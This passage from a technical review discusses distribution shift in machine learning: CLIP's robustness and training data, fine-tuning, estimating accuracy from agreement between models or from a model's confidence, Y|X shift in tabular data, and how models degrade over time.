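That left the training distribution as the explanation. The elimination is convincing, particularly because the two caption experiments approach the question from opposite sides. But no one can measure the relevant kind of diversity in a data set before training, so the finding by Fang and colleagues does not predict how much robustness a given collection of images will provide.

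### Near-copies and whole styles

One possibility was that web data contain the test images or very similar pictures. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined LAION, a public web collection used to train open versions of CLIP. About 3% of the drawings in the test set ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION. CLIP's accuracy rose with the drawings' similarity to the training data, from 35% for the least similar drawings to 69% for near-duplicates.

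To remove this advantage, they found the image in ImageNet's training set most similar to each test drawing, then deleted every LAION image that was even closer to the drawing. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score roughly 14%, so the deleted images accounted for only about 5 of the 36 points of CLIP's lead.

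However, deleting a drawing of a dog that resembles a test image leaves other drawings, of dogs and of everything else. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) returned to the problem in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, this time to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics with flat textures. They then applied the classifiers to a data set from the first study that had been pruned against six test sets, and found that at least 6.4% of its images, or around 11 million, were renditions.

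Next they trained small CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on test sets from which they had also removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

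Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. On most of the individual rendition sets, the model trained on photographs was about 0.4 times as accurate as the model trained on a random sample, and this ratio barely changed between 4 million and 57 million training images. That stability is the main reason to expect a similar ratio for much larger models, which nobody had trained under these conditions. The paper challenges the group's earlier conclusion.

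The correction applies more to drawings than to photographs. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as CLIP models trained on the full mixture, so this part of CLIP's advantage doesn't depend on renditions. It may depend on LAION containing many objects at odd angles, but that is much harder to test because a classifier can't easily pick out images like those in ImageNet-A. There was also some transfer between styles, as models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

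### Which data count as familiar?

All these values of ρ use ImageNet accuracy as the ID accuracy, even for models that never trained on ImageNet. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this choice can change which models appear more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted data. The YFCC models lay mostly above the ImageNet models when the horizontal axis showed ImageNet accuracy, but mostly below them when it showed accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC.

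The reversal occurs because a model tends to do worse on a test set that doesn't match its training data. If that test set supplies the "ID" accuracy, the baseline predicts a low OOD accuracy, and the model easily exceeds it.

Shi and colleagues therefore replaced the line with a plane that uses accuracy on two data sets, x and y, one for each source of training data:

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

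With ImageNet alone as the reference, models trained on LAION had an average ρ of 5.96 points over four shifts. With ImageNet and LAION together as references, the average was within about half a point of zero. The plane also fitted far better, with R² on ImageNet-R rising from 0.216 to 0.982.

These values are close to zero partly because the fit of the plane included the LAION models. Models that Shi and colleagues downloaded and left out of the fit are a fairer test. Among these, the average ρ of open CLIP models trained on LAION fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

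CLIP's advantage is still real for a user who has sketches to classify, since a CLIP model classifies more of them correctly than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet score. Under the plane fit, this advantage counts as familiarity rather than robustness. LAION contains many renditions, so a test set drawn from it probably contains some too, and controlling for accuracy on that set removes part of the benefit of training on them.

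The term "in-distribution" (ID) loses its clear meaning when the training set is a large part of the web. A pencil sketch is clearly out of distribution for a network trained only on ImageNet. CLIP's training data contains both photographs and sketches, in different amounts, so ImageNet is no more its source distribution than ImageNet-Sketch is. Effective robustness then depends on the choice of reference data and baseline models as well as on the model, and a reported value can't be interpreted unless those choices are also reported.

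A user choosing between two finished models can avoid the problem by comparing their accuracy on labelled examples of the shifted data. Forecasting a new model's accuracy still requires knowing in advance which line the model will fall on.

### What fine-tuning does to the line

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model, which means they continue training it on a smaller data set for a particular task. The model then has two sources of training data, and the line it follows varies by task. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, the networks became more accurate on both familiar and shifted data but stayed on the line of models trained from scratch. On the wildlife cameras, they followed a different line, which also seemed to depend on weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small.

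Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's varied camera angles teach models to tolerate changes in viewpoint, and that this helps with a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and it would be hard to predict results on a new data set from it.

Pretrained models return to the old line on CIFAR-10 during fine-tuning. ImageNet's classes cover those of CIFAR-10, so a network trained on ImageNet can classify CIFAR-10 images without further training. Miller and colleagues found that such networks lay on a separate line, closer to the one where accuracy on the original and rebuilt test sets is equal. Andreassen and colleagues tested pretrained models after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Effective robustness generally rose to a peak and then declined. By the end of fine-tuning it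 had disappeared on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Larger and more varied pretraining data gave a higher peak.

Accuracy on the shifted data kept rising, but by less than the line predicts from the gain in accuracy on familiar data, so ρ fell.

Mania and Sra had attributed the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted test sets to models making similar mistakes. Pretrained models at their peak effective robustness, which lie above this line, fit that explanation because they made different mistakes. Every standard model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet test images, but the best pretrained model, stopped at its peak, classified a tenth of these correctly. After full fine-tuning, its errors were much more similar to those of the other models.

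CLIP loses its advantage in a similar way. When Radford and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's image vectors using ImageNet's labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet.

Preventing the loss is difficult. Andreassen and colleagues tried mixing the old training data back in during fine-tuning, keeping the old set of classes, and varying the order of easy and hard examples, but none of these preserved high effective robustness at high accuracy. Shi and colleagues got better results by averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. For models pretrained on LAION, this gave an average ρ of 8.3 points against the ImageNet line and 4.7 against the plane, compared with −1.3 and 2.0 for ordinary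 fine-tuning. They hesitated to call this a real gain because it is unclear what the training distribution of an averaged model is.

Full fine-tuning can give the best accuracy on shifted data and still eliminate a model's effective robustness. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven fine-tuning methods and finds the highest OOD robustness, 73%, when all of a model's weights are adjusted and the lowest, 61%, when only a final layer is trained. Robustness declined only slightly after training had converged. These results don't contradict the loss of effective robustness, because percentages this high describe performance on the new data rather than distance above a baseline.

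### Newer vision-language models

A larger set of CLIP models suggests that the line stays the same when the training data come from one source. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 84 zero-shot and 44 fine-tuned CLIP models with 127 other ImageNet models. They plotted accuracy on images that were difficult in a particular way, such as showing an unusual pose, against overall accuracy. CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images followed the same trend, while those trained on OpenAI's data followed a different one.

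A single value of ρ averages over differences between visual factors, and no data source was best on all of them. LAION models handled unusual shapes better, while models trained on OpenAI's data handled unusual poses and backgrounds better. As a group, CLIP models were more robust than the others on six of ten factors, including colour and texture, but less robust when an object was in an unusual pose or only partly visible.

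*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a fatigue test. It used an image generator to apply one of 14 changes, such as snow or a painting style, to a picture in gradual steps, and recorded the failure point, the smallest change at which a classifier gets the picture wrong. Over many pictures this gives a distribution of failure points, much like the scatter of lifetimes in an S–N test. Among more than 40 classifiers, the ranking changed with the kind of shift and its strength, so a test at one level of snow may pick the wrong model for heavier snow. However, strength is measured by a setting of the generator, so an amount of snow cannot be compared with an amount of painting style or with the snow on a real road.

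Dünkel and colleagues also found that pretraining on images without labels made models more robust than pretraining with labels on a larger data set. This seems to conflict with the view that only the training distribution matters. But they measured the relative drop in accuracy, which, unlike ρ, doesn't control for ID accuracy.

Techniques meant to make models robust still often fail on natural images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy fell to 38% on one set of naturally difficult images, and that a version of CLIP designed to be robust scored 34% on ImageNet-A, lower than ordinary CLIP.

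For chat models that accept images, the accuracy on each axis depends on how the question is asked. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), whose tests include GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, finds that multiple-choice questions with randomly chosen wrong answers inflate scores, and that harder wrong answers lower them by 10–15%. That drop is larger than most of the values of ρ that Taori and colleagues found, so a comparison between two data sets means little unless the answer options are equally hard on both. The wording of the question may matter too, but according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), current benchmarks rarely vary it systematically.

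The plane cannot be used for many of these models because it requires knowing what each model trained on, which developers often keep private. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) defines a shift relative to a narrower reference, the instruction-tuning data, which contains the examples that teach a model to answer questions about images. Developers know what is in that data. But the definition leaves out the much larger pretraining set, and in the experiments on renditions, the pretraining images determined whether a model could recognise a drawing.

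## Estimating accuracy on unlabelled data from agreement between models

A hospital considering a network from elsewhere has plenty of its own X-rays, but few with expert-checked diagnoses. The accuracy line is little help because fitting its slope and intercept requires labels from the new setting, whereas measuring how often two networks give the same answer does not. Baek, Jiang and colleagues found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) that rates of agreement between networks also follow a line, which is nearly the same as the accuracy line.

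### Two lines that nearly coincide

Two models agree on an input when they give the same answer, right or wrong. Baek and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of networks on more than 20 shifts and applied the probit transform to the agreement rates, as for accuracy. Where accuracies lay close to a line, agreement rates did too, with a similar slope and intercept, and where accuracies scattered, agreement rates also scattered. They used agreement to estimate OOD accuracies without labels, and the last column of the table gives the average error of these estimates in percentage points.

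| Shifted data | Accuracy: slope (R²) | Agreement: slope (R²) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt test set | 0.84 (0.999) | 0.86 (0.997) | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 0.77 (0.999) | 0.84 (0.996) | 3.9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.95 (0.997) | 0.97 (0.993) | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.83 (0.995) | 0.87 (0.996) | 1.5 |
| Satellite images | 0.95 (0.998) | 0.95 (0.995) | 1.3 |
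| Wildlife cameras | 0.70 (0.738) | 0.41 (0.424) | 5.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.37 (0.263) | 0.38 (0.226) | 5.5 |

The match has no obvious explanation. If one model in a pair were perfect, agreement would equal the other's accuracy, but the match also holds for pairs of poor models. The match does not hold for every kind of model. On CIFAR-10 with fog, random forests and other older methods lie on the same accuracy line as the networks, but their agreement follows different lines, so estimates based on it would be wrong.

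### From agreement to an estimate

ALine-S, the simpler version of the method, fits a line to the probits of the agreement rates and applies it to each network's ID accuracy. Suppose a hospital has three networks, A, B and C. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Pair | Agreement on familiar X-rays (probit) | Agreement on new X-rays (probit) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% (1.28) | 79.5% (0.82) |
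| A and C | 85% (1.04) | 73.5% (0.63) |
| B and C | 80% (0.84) | 68.2% (0.47) |

The line through these points has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.2. If network A has an ID accuracy of 92%, the probit of that accuracy is 1.41. Network A's estimated accuracy at the new hospital is then Φ(0.8 × 1.41 − 0.2), or about 82%. This estimate doesn't use any diagnoses from the new hospital.

A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how far each pair lies from the line. Write z for a model's probit ID accuracy, z′ for its unknown probit OOD accuracy, and eᵢⱼ for the distance of the pair i, j above the agreement line. Then

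½(z′ᵢ + z′ⱼ) = a · ½(zᵢ + zⱼ) + b + eᵢⱼ

Each pair of models gives one such equation, and with three or more models, least squares can solve the equations for all the z′. A network gets a lower accuracy estimate if it agrees with the others less on the new data than the line predicts. The errors in the first table are for this version.

On most shifts with a tight line, the estimates are off by one or two points. The error is larger on CIFAR-10.2, where the agreement line is just as tight but steeper than the accuracy line. For a network with 95% ID accuracy, the accuracy line gives 84%, but a user without labels would have only the agreement line's estimate of 88%.

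The method can use copies of one network saved during a single training run instead of a large collection of networks. When Baek and colleagues did this, the average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. A deployer still needs inputs from the new setting, but can fit the constants before anyone has recorded a failure there. This is closer to how an engineer uses a fatigue curve than fitting a line to known errors is.

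### When agreement and accuracy share a line

*Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) uses the same two-Gaussian model that Miller and colleagues had used to explain the accuracy line. If a shift only moves the Gaussians closer together or makes them noisier, it multiplies every linear classifier's probit accuracy by m, the slope of the accuracy line.

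Agreement also depends on ρ, the correlation between two classifiers' scores within a class:

agreement = P(Z₁ ≤ x₁, Z₂ ≤ x₂) + P(Z₁ ≤ −x₁, Z₂ ≤ −x₂)

Z₁ and Z₂ are standard normal variables with correlation ρ. The first term is the probability that both classifiers are right, and the second is the probability that both are wrong. The shift multiplies x₁ and x₂ by m and leaves ρ unchanged, but this doesn't in general multiply the probit of agreement by m.

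Two classifiers with 90% ID accuracy have a true OOD accuracy of 82% under a shift with m = 0.7. The intercept is zero in this model, so one pair is enough to estimate the slope. The estimated OOD accuracy is 77% if ρ is 0, 80% if ρ is 0.3, and 86% if ρ is 0.9. The last estimate is too high because near-copies keep agreeing while both get worse. The accuracy and agreement lines therefore coincide only when ρ is within a certain range, which narrows and moves towards zero as the shift grows. At m = 0.2, the simulated classifiers no longer fell on the agreement line at all, although their accuracies still fell exactly on a line.

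The theory treats a partly trained classifier as a mixture of the best possible classifier and a random starting point. With equal noise in all directions, the average ρ for two classifiers is x₁x₂/x*², where x₁ and x₂ are their probit accuracies and x* is that of the best classifier. If the best possible accuracy is 97.7%, two classifiers at 90% have an average ρ of about 0.41. If it is only 92%, their average ρ is about 0.83, which is too high. So the method should work better on tasks that some model can do very well. The method also needs many dimensions, because random starting points are then nearly perpendicular and ρ stays close to its average. When most of the variation lies in a few directions, ρ differs widely from pair to pair and the agreement points scatter.

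This last prediction held on real images. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image vectors and tested them on 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10. The agreement line was clearly looser than the accuracy line for six corruptions, the same six that left the variation most concentrated. For Gaussian noise, for example, R² was 0.78 for agreement and 0.93 for accuracy. In these cases a user would have rejected a usable accuracy line, which is safer than trusting an unusable one.

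The dangerous mistake is a tidy agreement line where accuracy has none. A theorem goes some way towards excluding it. If a model with probit accuracy x lies a distance δ below the accuracy line, this pushes some pair off the agreement line by at least

[2Φ(m√(x*² − x²)) − 1] · δ

With x* = 2, x = 1 and m = 0.7, that is 77% of δ. But the bound covers only one of three contributions to a pair's distance from the line, and the other two could cancel that contribution. The theory also assumes that each label stays with its own cloud.

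### Fine-tuned copies agree too much

Copies made by briefly fine-tuning one pretrained model may share most of their errors. Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*. They made groups of copies that differed in only one respect: the random starting weights of the final layer, the order of the training data, or which tenth of the data each copy saw.

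Only random final layers reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two, agreement hardly fell on the shifted data, so the estimates were too optimistic. The table gives average errors as a percentage of the true score.

| What differs between copies | CIFAR-10 corruptions (CLIP) | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the final layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% |
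| Order of the data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% |
| Subset of the data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% |

Saxena and colleagues don't explain this, but the Gaussian model suggests an explanation. Two classifiers that start from the same weights retain part of them after training, which brings ρ close to 1. Networks trained from scratch for many passes drift so far apart that any one of the three differences is enough.

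Mixing base models also worked for text. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and other language models, all with at most 7 billion parameters, fell on one accuracy line and one matching agreement line. The method was unreliable for pretrained models used without task-specific fine-tuning, which is how people use most chat models.

### Estimates from a model's own confidence

Estimating accuracy from agreement requires several models. One can also estimate accuracy from a single classifier by averaging the probabilities it gives its answers on the new data. This estimate is usually too high because networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

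*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a better rule, average thresholded confidence (ATC). If a network is wrong on 8% of labelled ID data, ATC picks the threshold that 8% of its confidence scores on those data fall below. If 21% of scores on the new data fall below the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 79%. With standard corrections for overconfidence applied to both methods, ATC's average error was 0.8 points on rebuilt versions of ImageNet and similar natural shifts, compared with 6.0 for averaged confidence. ATC's average error rose to between 6.6 and 18.3 points when the new images showed types of animal or object that were missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar kinds within a familiar class.

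Neither approach is better on every data set. Baek and colleagues found ATC slightly better on ImageNet-V2 and much worse on Camelyon17, where its error was 11.9 points. *ODP-Bench* compares the two on 29 data sets. For each, it reports the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, where 1 means the method ranks the models in exactly the right order. Agreement had a correlation above 0.7 on 20 data sets, and ATC on 19.

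| Shifted data | Agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 corruptions | 0.991 | 0.951 |
| Satellite images | 0.859 | 0.964 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.508 | 0.669 |
| Waterbirds, hardest group | 0.473 | 0.219 |
| Chest X-rays, hardest group | −0.530 | 0.052 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.637 | 0.296 |

On the last two, the model ranked highest by agreement would probably have been a bad choice. Shortcuts seem to be a large part of the reason. Networks that rely on the same shortcut make the same mistakes, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right. In a collection of celebrity portraits, for example, networks learn to associate blond hair with women and then confidently label blond men as not blond. The methods kept working when *ODP-Bench* split a data set into groups without such a strong false cue.

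### Outside references and worst cases

One remedy is to add a model with different training. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) blends a network's probabilities with CLIP's and estimates accuracy from how well the network matches the blend. Over 18 groups of tests, the average error of these estimates was 6.5 points, against 8.5 for ATC and 14.9 for a method that takes the disagreement between two networks as their error rate. The comparison did not include the agreement line. The gain was uneven, with an error of 2.1 points on natural variants of CIFAR-10 but 12.4 on handwritten digits, where a simpler confidence method had an error of 2.0. With random numbers in place of CLIP, the average error was still 8.1, so CLIP's knowledge accounts for only part of the method's accuracy.

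Mahbub and Biswas (2026) use no data from the new setting. Their score, *STAMP*, compares how much a model's output changes between two X-rays of the same patient with how much it changes between patients. Across 44 chest X-ray models, STAMP's rank correlation with accuracy (measured by AUC) averaged 0.715 over four outside collections, compared with 0.380 for ATC and 0.320 for agreement. This is impressive for choosing a model, but a model's score is the same for every hospital, so it can't predict whether the model will do worse at one hospital than another. The correlation was also only 0.311 on one of the four collections, which tests for pneumonia alone.

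A cautious user may prefer an upper limit on the error to a best estimate, since estimates are often too optimistic under large shifts. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) refines a method that trains a second network, the critic, to agree with the original on familiar data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. If the ID error is 8% and the critic's disagreement rises from 2% to 20%, the error on the new data is at most 8 + 18 = 26%, plus an allowance for sampling. *ODD* tightens this limit by not training the critic to disagree on new inputs that resemble the familiar ones. The limit holds only if the original network's disagreement with the correct labels rises no more than its disagreement with the critic, and if the same rule determines the correct labels in both settings.

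### Identical inputs, different right answers

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Garg and colleagues prove that even perfect knowledge of the training distribution and the new inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy, unless assumptions about the shift leave only one possible relation between the new inputs and their right answers. If two relations are possible, they give different probabilities to some answer on some inputs, and a classifier that gives that answer on those inputs has a different accuracy under each relation.

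Both possibilities can be ordinary. Suppose the training hospital has 500 sick and 500 healthy patients. A hazy patch shows on the X-rays of 300 of the sick and 50 of the healthy, and the network predicts "sick" whenever an X-ray shows a patch. It is right about 300 sick and 450 healthy patients, so its accuracy is 75%. At a new hospital, 150 of 1,000 X-rays show a patch.

In one scenario, the chance of disease for patients with and without a patch is the same as before (covariate shift). Of the patients with a patch, 86% are sick, and of those without one, 69% are healthy, so the network is right for about 717 of the 1,000 patients, or 72%. In the other scenario, patches are as common among sick and healthy patients as before, but the disease is rarer, and only 100 patients are sick. A patch shows in 60 of them and in 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so 150 patients have a patch, as in the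 first scenario. The network is now right for the 60 sick patients with a patch and the 810 healthy patients without one, or 87% of the total.

The X-rays are the same in both worlds, so each network makes the same predictions with the same confidence, and each pair of networks agrees equally often in both. Any method that uses only the X-rays and the networks' outputs must give the same accuracy estimate for both worlds, and in one of them that estimate is wrong by more than 7 points, however many X-rays are available. The error can be far larger. If the two Gaussian clouds swapped labels, agreement would lie perfectly on a line with slope 1, but a classifier with an estimated accuracy of 90% would have a true accuracy of 10%.

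### Which failures a user can notice

A loose agreement line is the clearest warning that the accuracy estimate may be wrong, and even moderate looseness matters. Saxena and colleagues trusted the method only where R² was above 0.95. On CIFAR-100 images blurred as if through frosted glass, R² was 0.93 and the average error of ALine-D was 66% of the true accuracy. ATC had a smaller error than ALine-D on 11 of the 12 shifts they excluded for this reason, so it is an alternative when the line is loose. If agreement between fine-tuned copies barely falls on plainly different data, the copies may be too alike, and retraining with new random final layers will show whether they were. A large gap between the agreement and confidence estimates also means that at least one of them is wrong.

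None of these checks can detect a shortcut the models share if it leaves the line intact, or a change in the right answers for the same inputs (Y|X shift). Other knowledge sometimes can, as in the hospital example, where 39% of patients are sick in one scenario and 10% in the other. A doctor there would probably know which figure is closer to the truth. If not, checking about 100 diagnoses would usually be enough to tell.

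## Tabular records and the passage of time after deployment

Much of the machine learning in daily use works on tables, such as a bank's records of applicants' income and age. A row in a table often lacks some of the information needed to label it correctly, whereas a photograph of a cat usually contains all of it. Y|X shifts are therefore more likely in tabular data, and unlabelled data can't reveal them. Two studies from 2023 disagree about whether accuracy-on-the-line holds under these conditions.

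### Two studies of tabular data

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health care, finance, education and public policy. Each task has its own shift, such as a new region or a different type of insurance. They tuned 19 methods, including neural networks, boosted trees (which add up many small decision trees) and several methods designed for robustness. The drop in accuracy from in-distribution (ID) to out-of-distribution (OOD) data for a well-tuned tree model ranged from 1.25 percentage points, for predicting income in a new region, to 34.5 points, for predicting whether pupils at a new school would answer their next question correctly. Across all tasks and methods, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.81.

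In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared 22 algorithms on five data sets, three from the US census and two on traffic. They trained each algorithm with 200 settings for every pair of sources, more than 86,000 configurations in all. They plotted each pair separately, and most of the lines fit the results poorly.

They also divided each drop in accuracy into two parts, using a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of an input x in the two sources, the method reweights both data sets so that x counts in proportion to

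p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This favours inputs that are common in both places. The Y|X part of the drop is how much less accurate the model is on these shared inputs with the new place's labels than with the old place's. The rest of the drop is the covariate part.

| Shift | Outcome to predict | Drop (points) | Y\|X part of the drop | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger to older Californians (artificial) | Income above $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |
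| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| New York City to Bogotá | Taxi ride over 30 minutes | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Moved house in the past year | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| California to Puerto Rico | Income above $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| California to Oregon | Severe road accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |

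The two shifts with the smallest Y|X part have the best lines. The size of the drop is little help in predicting the line, since the first shift and the one to Puerto Rico reduce accuracy by about the same amount but have different lines. The Y|X part isn't a precise guide either, since it accounts for the whole drop in Bogotá, where the line is much better than in Oregon. The seven cases were also hand-picked, and Liu and colleagues had to create the purest covariate shift themselves by resampling people by age.

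Y|X shift was common outside these cases too. In most of the 169 source pairs where performance dropped by more than 8 points, Y|X shift accounted for more of the drop than covariate shift did (the paper reports 80% of pairs in one place and 87.2% in another). A revised version of the paper, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, compared 60,000 configurations and again found Y|X shifts the most prevalent. Methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

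### Why the results differ

The correlation of 0.81 pools 15 tasks, so part of it reflects that some tasks are easier than others on both ID and OOD data. Within individual tasks, the trend is clearer in some than in others. For predicting which colleges have low completion rates, the published accuracies of the 19 methods give a correlation of about 0.92. For diabetes, the accuracies of all 19 methods lie within half a point of each other on ID data and within a point on OOD data, too narrow a range to show a linear trend.

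Some of the models had hardly learned anything. In a task on home-equity loans, 8 of 12 methods scored exactly 74.5% on ID data and 43.1% on OOD data. The 31.4-point drop equals the change in the share of borrowers with a positive label, as it would if those models predicted the same label for every borrower. CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, scored 15 points higher on OOD data (58.2%), but a developer choosing by ID accuracy would have rejected it because it scored slightly lower on ID data (72.7%).

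Gardner and colleagues also report that ID accuracy and the change in the share of positive labels together explain about 99% of the variance in OOD accuracy. That would be close to a failure law, and useful to a hospital that knows roughly how common a disease is before it has checked any predictions. But the figure is hard to reconcile with the individual tasks. Accuracy fell by 14.5 points in a task on public health insurance, where the share of positive labels changed by 41 points, but by 34.5 points in the task on pupils' answers, where the share changed by only 26 points. One possible explanation is that the regression had no constant term, in which case software often measures variation from zero instead of from the average. Measured that way, guessing 70% every time would explain 97% of the variation if accuracies averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 13 points.

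Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the drop and their measure of Y|X shift. However, that measure compares a network's internal activations on the two sets of inputs without using labels from the new setting, so it can't detect a change in the right answers. Gardner and colleagues describe all their measures of shift as approximate.

The training data also differed. For income, Gardner and colleagues trained on several regions and held one out, so their models learned a blend of regional relations. Liu and colleagues trained on a single state and chose their examples to cover a wide range of Y|X shifts. This may explain much of why the drop was 1.25 points in one study and 10.3 in the other on nearly the same question.

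### An unrecorded factor that changes the right answer

In the Puerto Rican case, Liu and colleagues found that the relation had changed most for college graduates in fields such as management, finance and education. The likely cause they found was that the data had no column for English proficiency, although such jobs depend on communication and Puerto Ricans mostly speak Spanish.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a gap matters. Take graduates whose records are identical, and let c stand for whether a person speaks fluent English. Then

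P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c) · P(c | x)

where the sum runs over fluent and not fluent. Suppose that in both places 70% of the fluent graduates and 20% of the others earn more than $50,000. If 90% are fluent in the first place, then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 65%, earn that much. A model that sees only the record should answer "yes" for all of them, and it is right 65% of the time. If only 20% are fluent in the second place, the share of high earners is 30%. The best answer for the same record is now "no", and the model's accuracy falls to 30%.

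A model that always answered "no" would score 35% in the first location and 70% in the second, so the ranking of the two models reverses. If the data included a column for fluency, a model could answer "yes" for fluent graduates and "no" for the others. That model would score 71% in the first location and 78% in the second.

The first model's drop of 35 points is the change in the share of fluent speakers (0.7) times the difference between the two groups' rates (0.5). In a third place with 60% fluent speakers, the drop would be 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 points. Once someone has identified the missing factor, its frequency can serve as a load variable. A language survey could measure this frequency before the model makes any predictions there.

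Liu and colleagues added a language column to the census data. The performance drop for boosted trees between California and Puerto Rico fell from 10.3 points to 2.1, and all 22 algorithms improved in Puerto Rico. The same column brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, presumably because language isn't what distinguishes its labour market from California's. A variable that helps with one shift may thus be useless for another, even with the same model and task.

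The missing factor often affects the inputs too. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows that a change in a hidden factor can shift the inputs, the outcomes and the relation between them at once. In one simulation, the outcome rises with the input within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that it falls. Columns that carry information about the hidden factor help the model even if they don't cause the outcome, which helps explain why models that use every available column often do best on new data.

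When nobody can name the factor, a few labelled cases from the new place can partly make up for not knowing it. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 7,650 shifts from one state to another. They wrote each census row as text, used a language model to turn the text into a vector, and trained a small network on the vectors. On the insurance task, fine-tuning that network with 32 labelled people from the new state raised performance by 1.2 points on average, and by 5.4 points on the 500 state pairs with the worst Y|X shifts.

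### How models age

A fixed network's weights don't wear out, so its expected accuracy would be the same in ten years as today if the joint distribution of inputs and answers never changed. Time since training therefore differs from the cycle count in a fatigue test, where the load cycles themselves lengthen a crack in the metal. Calendar time can stand in for load only to the extent that the world changes at a steady rate, and a hospital that replaces its booking system may change more in a week than in the previous five years.

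Ordinary testing can hide this kind of decline. If a developer shuffles records from all dates before splitting them into training and test data, the model is trained and tested on the same period. *Aeolus* (2025), a study of flight delays, compares shuffled splits with splits by date for seven models. The models' AUC was 0.057 higher on average with shuffled splits.

The broadest test of ageing comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They used 32 data sets on weather in Basel, waiting times at outpatient clinics, flight delays and share prices, and left out any with abrupt changes. On each they trained four kinds of model: a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network. For each of the 128 combinations they simulated 20,000 deployments. A deployment meant training on one year of data up to a random date t₀ and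 testing on data from dT days later. They recorded the relative error

E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the mean squared error. A value of 2 means that the error has doubled since training.

Models degraded in 91% of the combinations, although Vela and colleagues don't say how large an increase in error they counted as degradation. Some errors grew gradually, no faster than linearly. Others stayed low for a long time and then rose steeply. For example, a neural network predicted the weather well for about a year before its error rose, while a linear regression on the same data remained accurate for several years. In a third group, the typical error changed little but the gap between good and bad cases widened, so the problem would not have shown up in an average.

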